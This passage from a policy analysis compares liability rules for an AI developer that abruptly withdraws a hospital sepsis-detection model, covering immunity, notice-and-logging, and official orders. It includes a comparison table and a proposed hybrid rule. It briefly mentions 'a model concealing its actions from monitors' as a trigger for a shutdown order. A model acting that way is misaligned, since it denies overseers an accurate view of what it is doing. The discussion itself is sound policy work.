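**This rule protects only ordered acts, and the developer pays.** It copies the oil-spill clause. An official orders the withdrawal, and the order protects the cloud companies and resellers that carry it out. It also protects the developer from punitive damages and from customers' claims for lost business. The developer must still compensate injured patients, whether or not it was careless, so the woman gets paid. The developer also has reason to arrange the standby, because $200,000 plus $100,000 in expected compensation is much less than $1 million.

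The weakness is that orders take time. At $5 million a day in expected harm, waiting six hours for an order costs $1.25 million, more than the abrupt withdrawal itself. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would also have to determine that an incident had already occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model concealing its actions from monitors. Signs that somebody is planning an attack might not be enough. The FRONTIER Act would suit this case better because it covers impending risks.

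| Rule | Who acts | Who is hurt | Who pays for the foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The developer, immediately | The patient, who gets no warning or standby | The patient and her insurer, or the hospital if it was careless |
| Gross negligence with notice and logging | The developer, after or while warning customers | The patient, though a warning may reduce the harm | The patient if the developer met the conditions; otherwise perhaps the developer |
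| Ordered acts only, developer pays | An official, then the developer and its contractors | Possibly the patient, though a standby is likely; everyone else during the wait | The developer |

A combination looks better than any of these rules alone. The developer could act first and send its log to an official within two working days. If the official confirmed that the danger was real or had reasonably appeared so, the developer would be protected from punitive damages and from claims over lost business. It would still have to compensate people who were physically injured, but a large developer can insure against a few such claims. Smaller developers might have to buy insurance before selling to hospitals, so that patients would still be paid if the developer went bankrupt. The power to order a shutdown could still be used against developers that refused to act.

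The patient might still get nothing because, like the Gulf workers, she could not prove what caused her harm. If the model would have caught 40 per cent of cases like hers in time, it would more likely than not have missed her sepsis, so the developer would owe nothing to her or to anyone else in her position. Unless the law made the developer pay each such patient 40 per cent of her losses, the developer would have little reason to arrange the standby.
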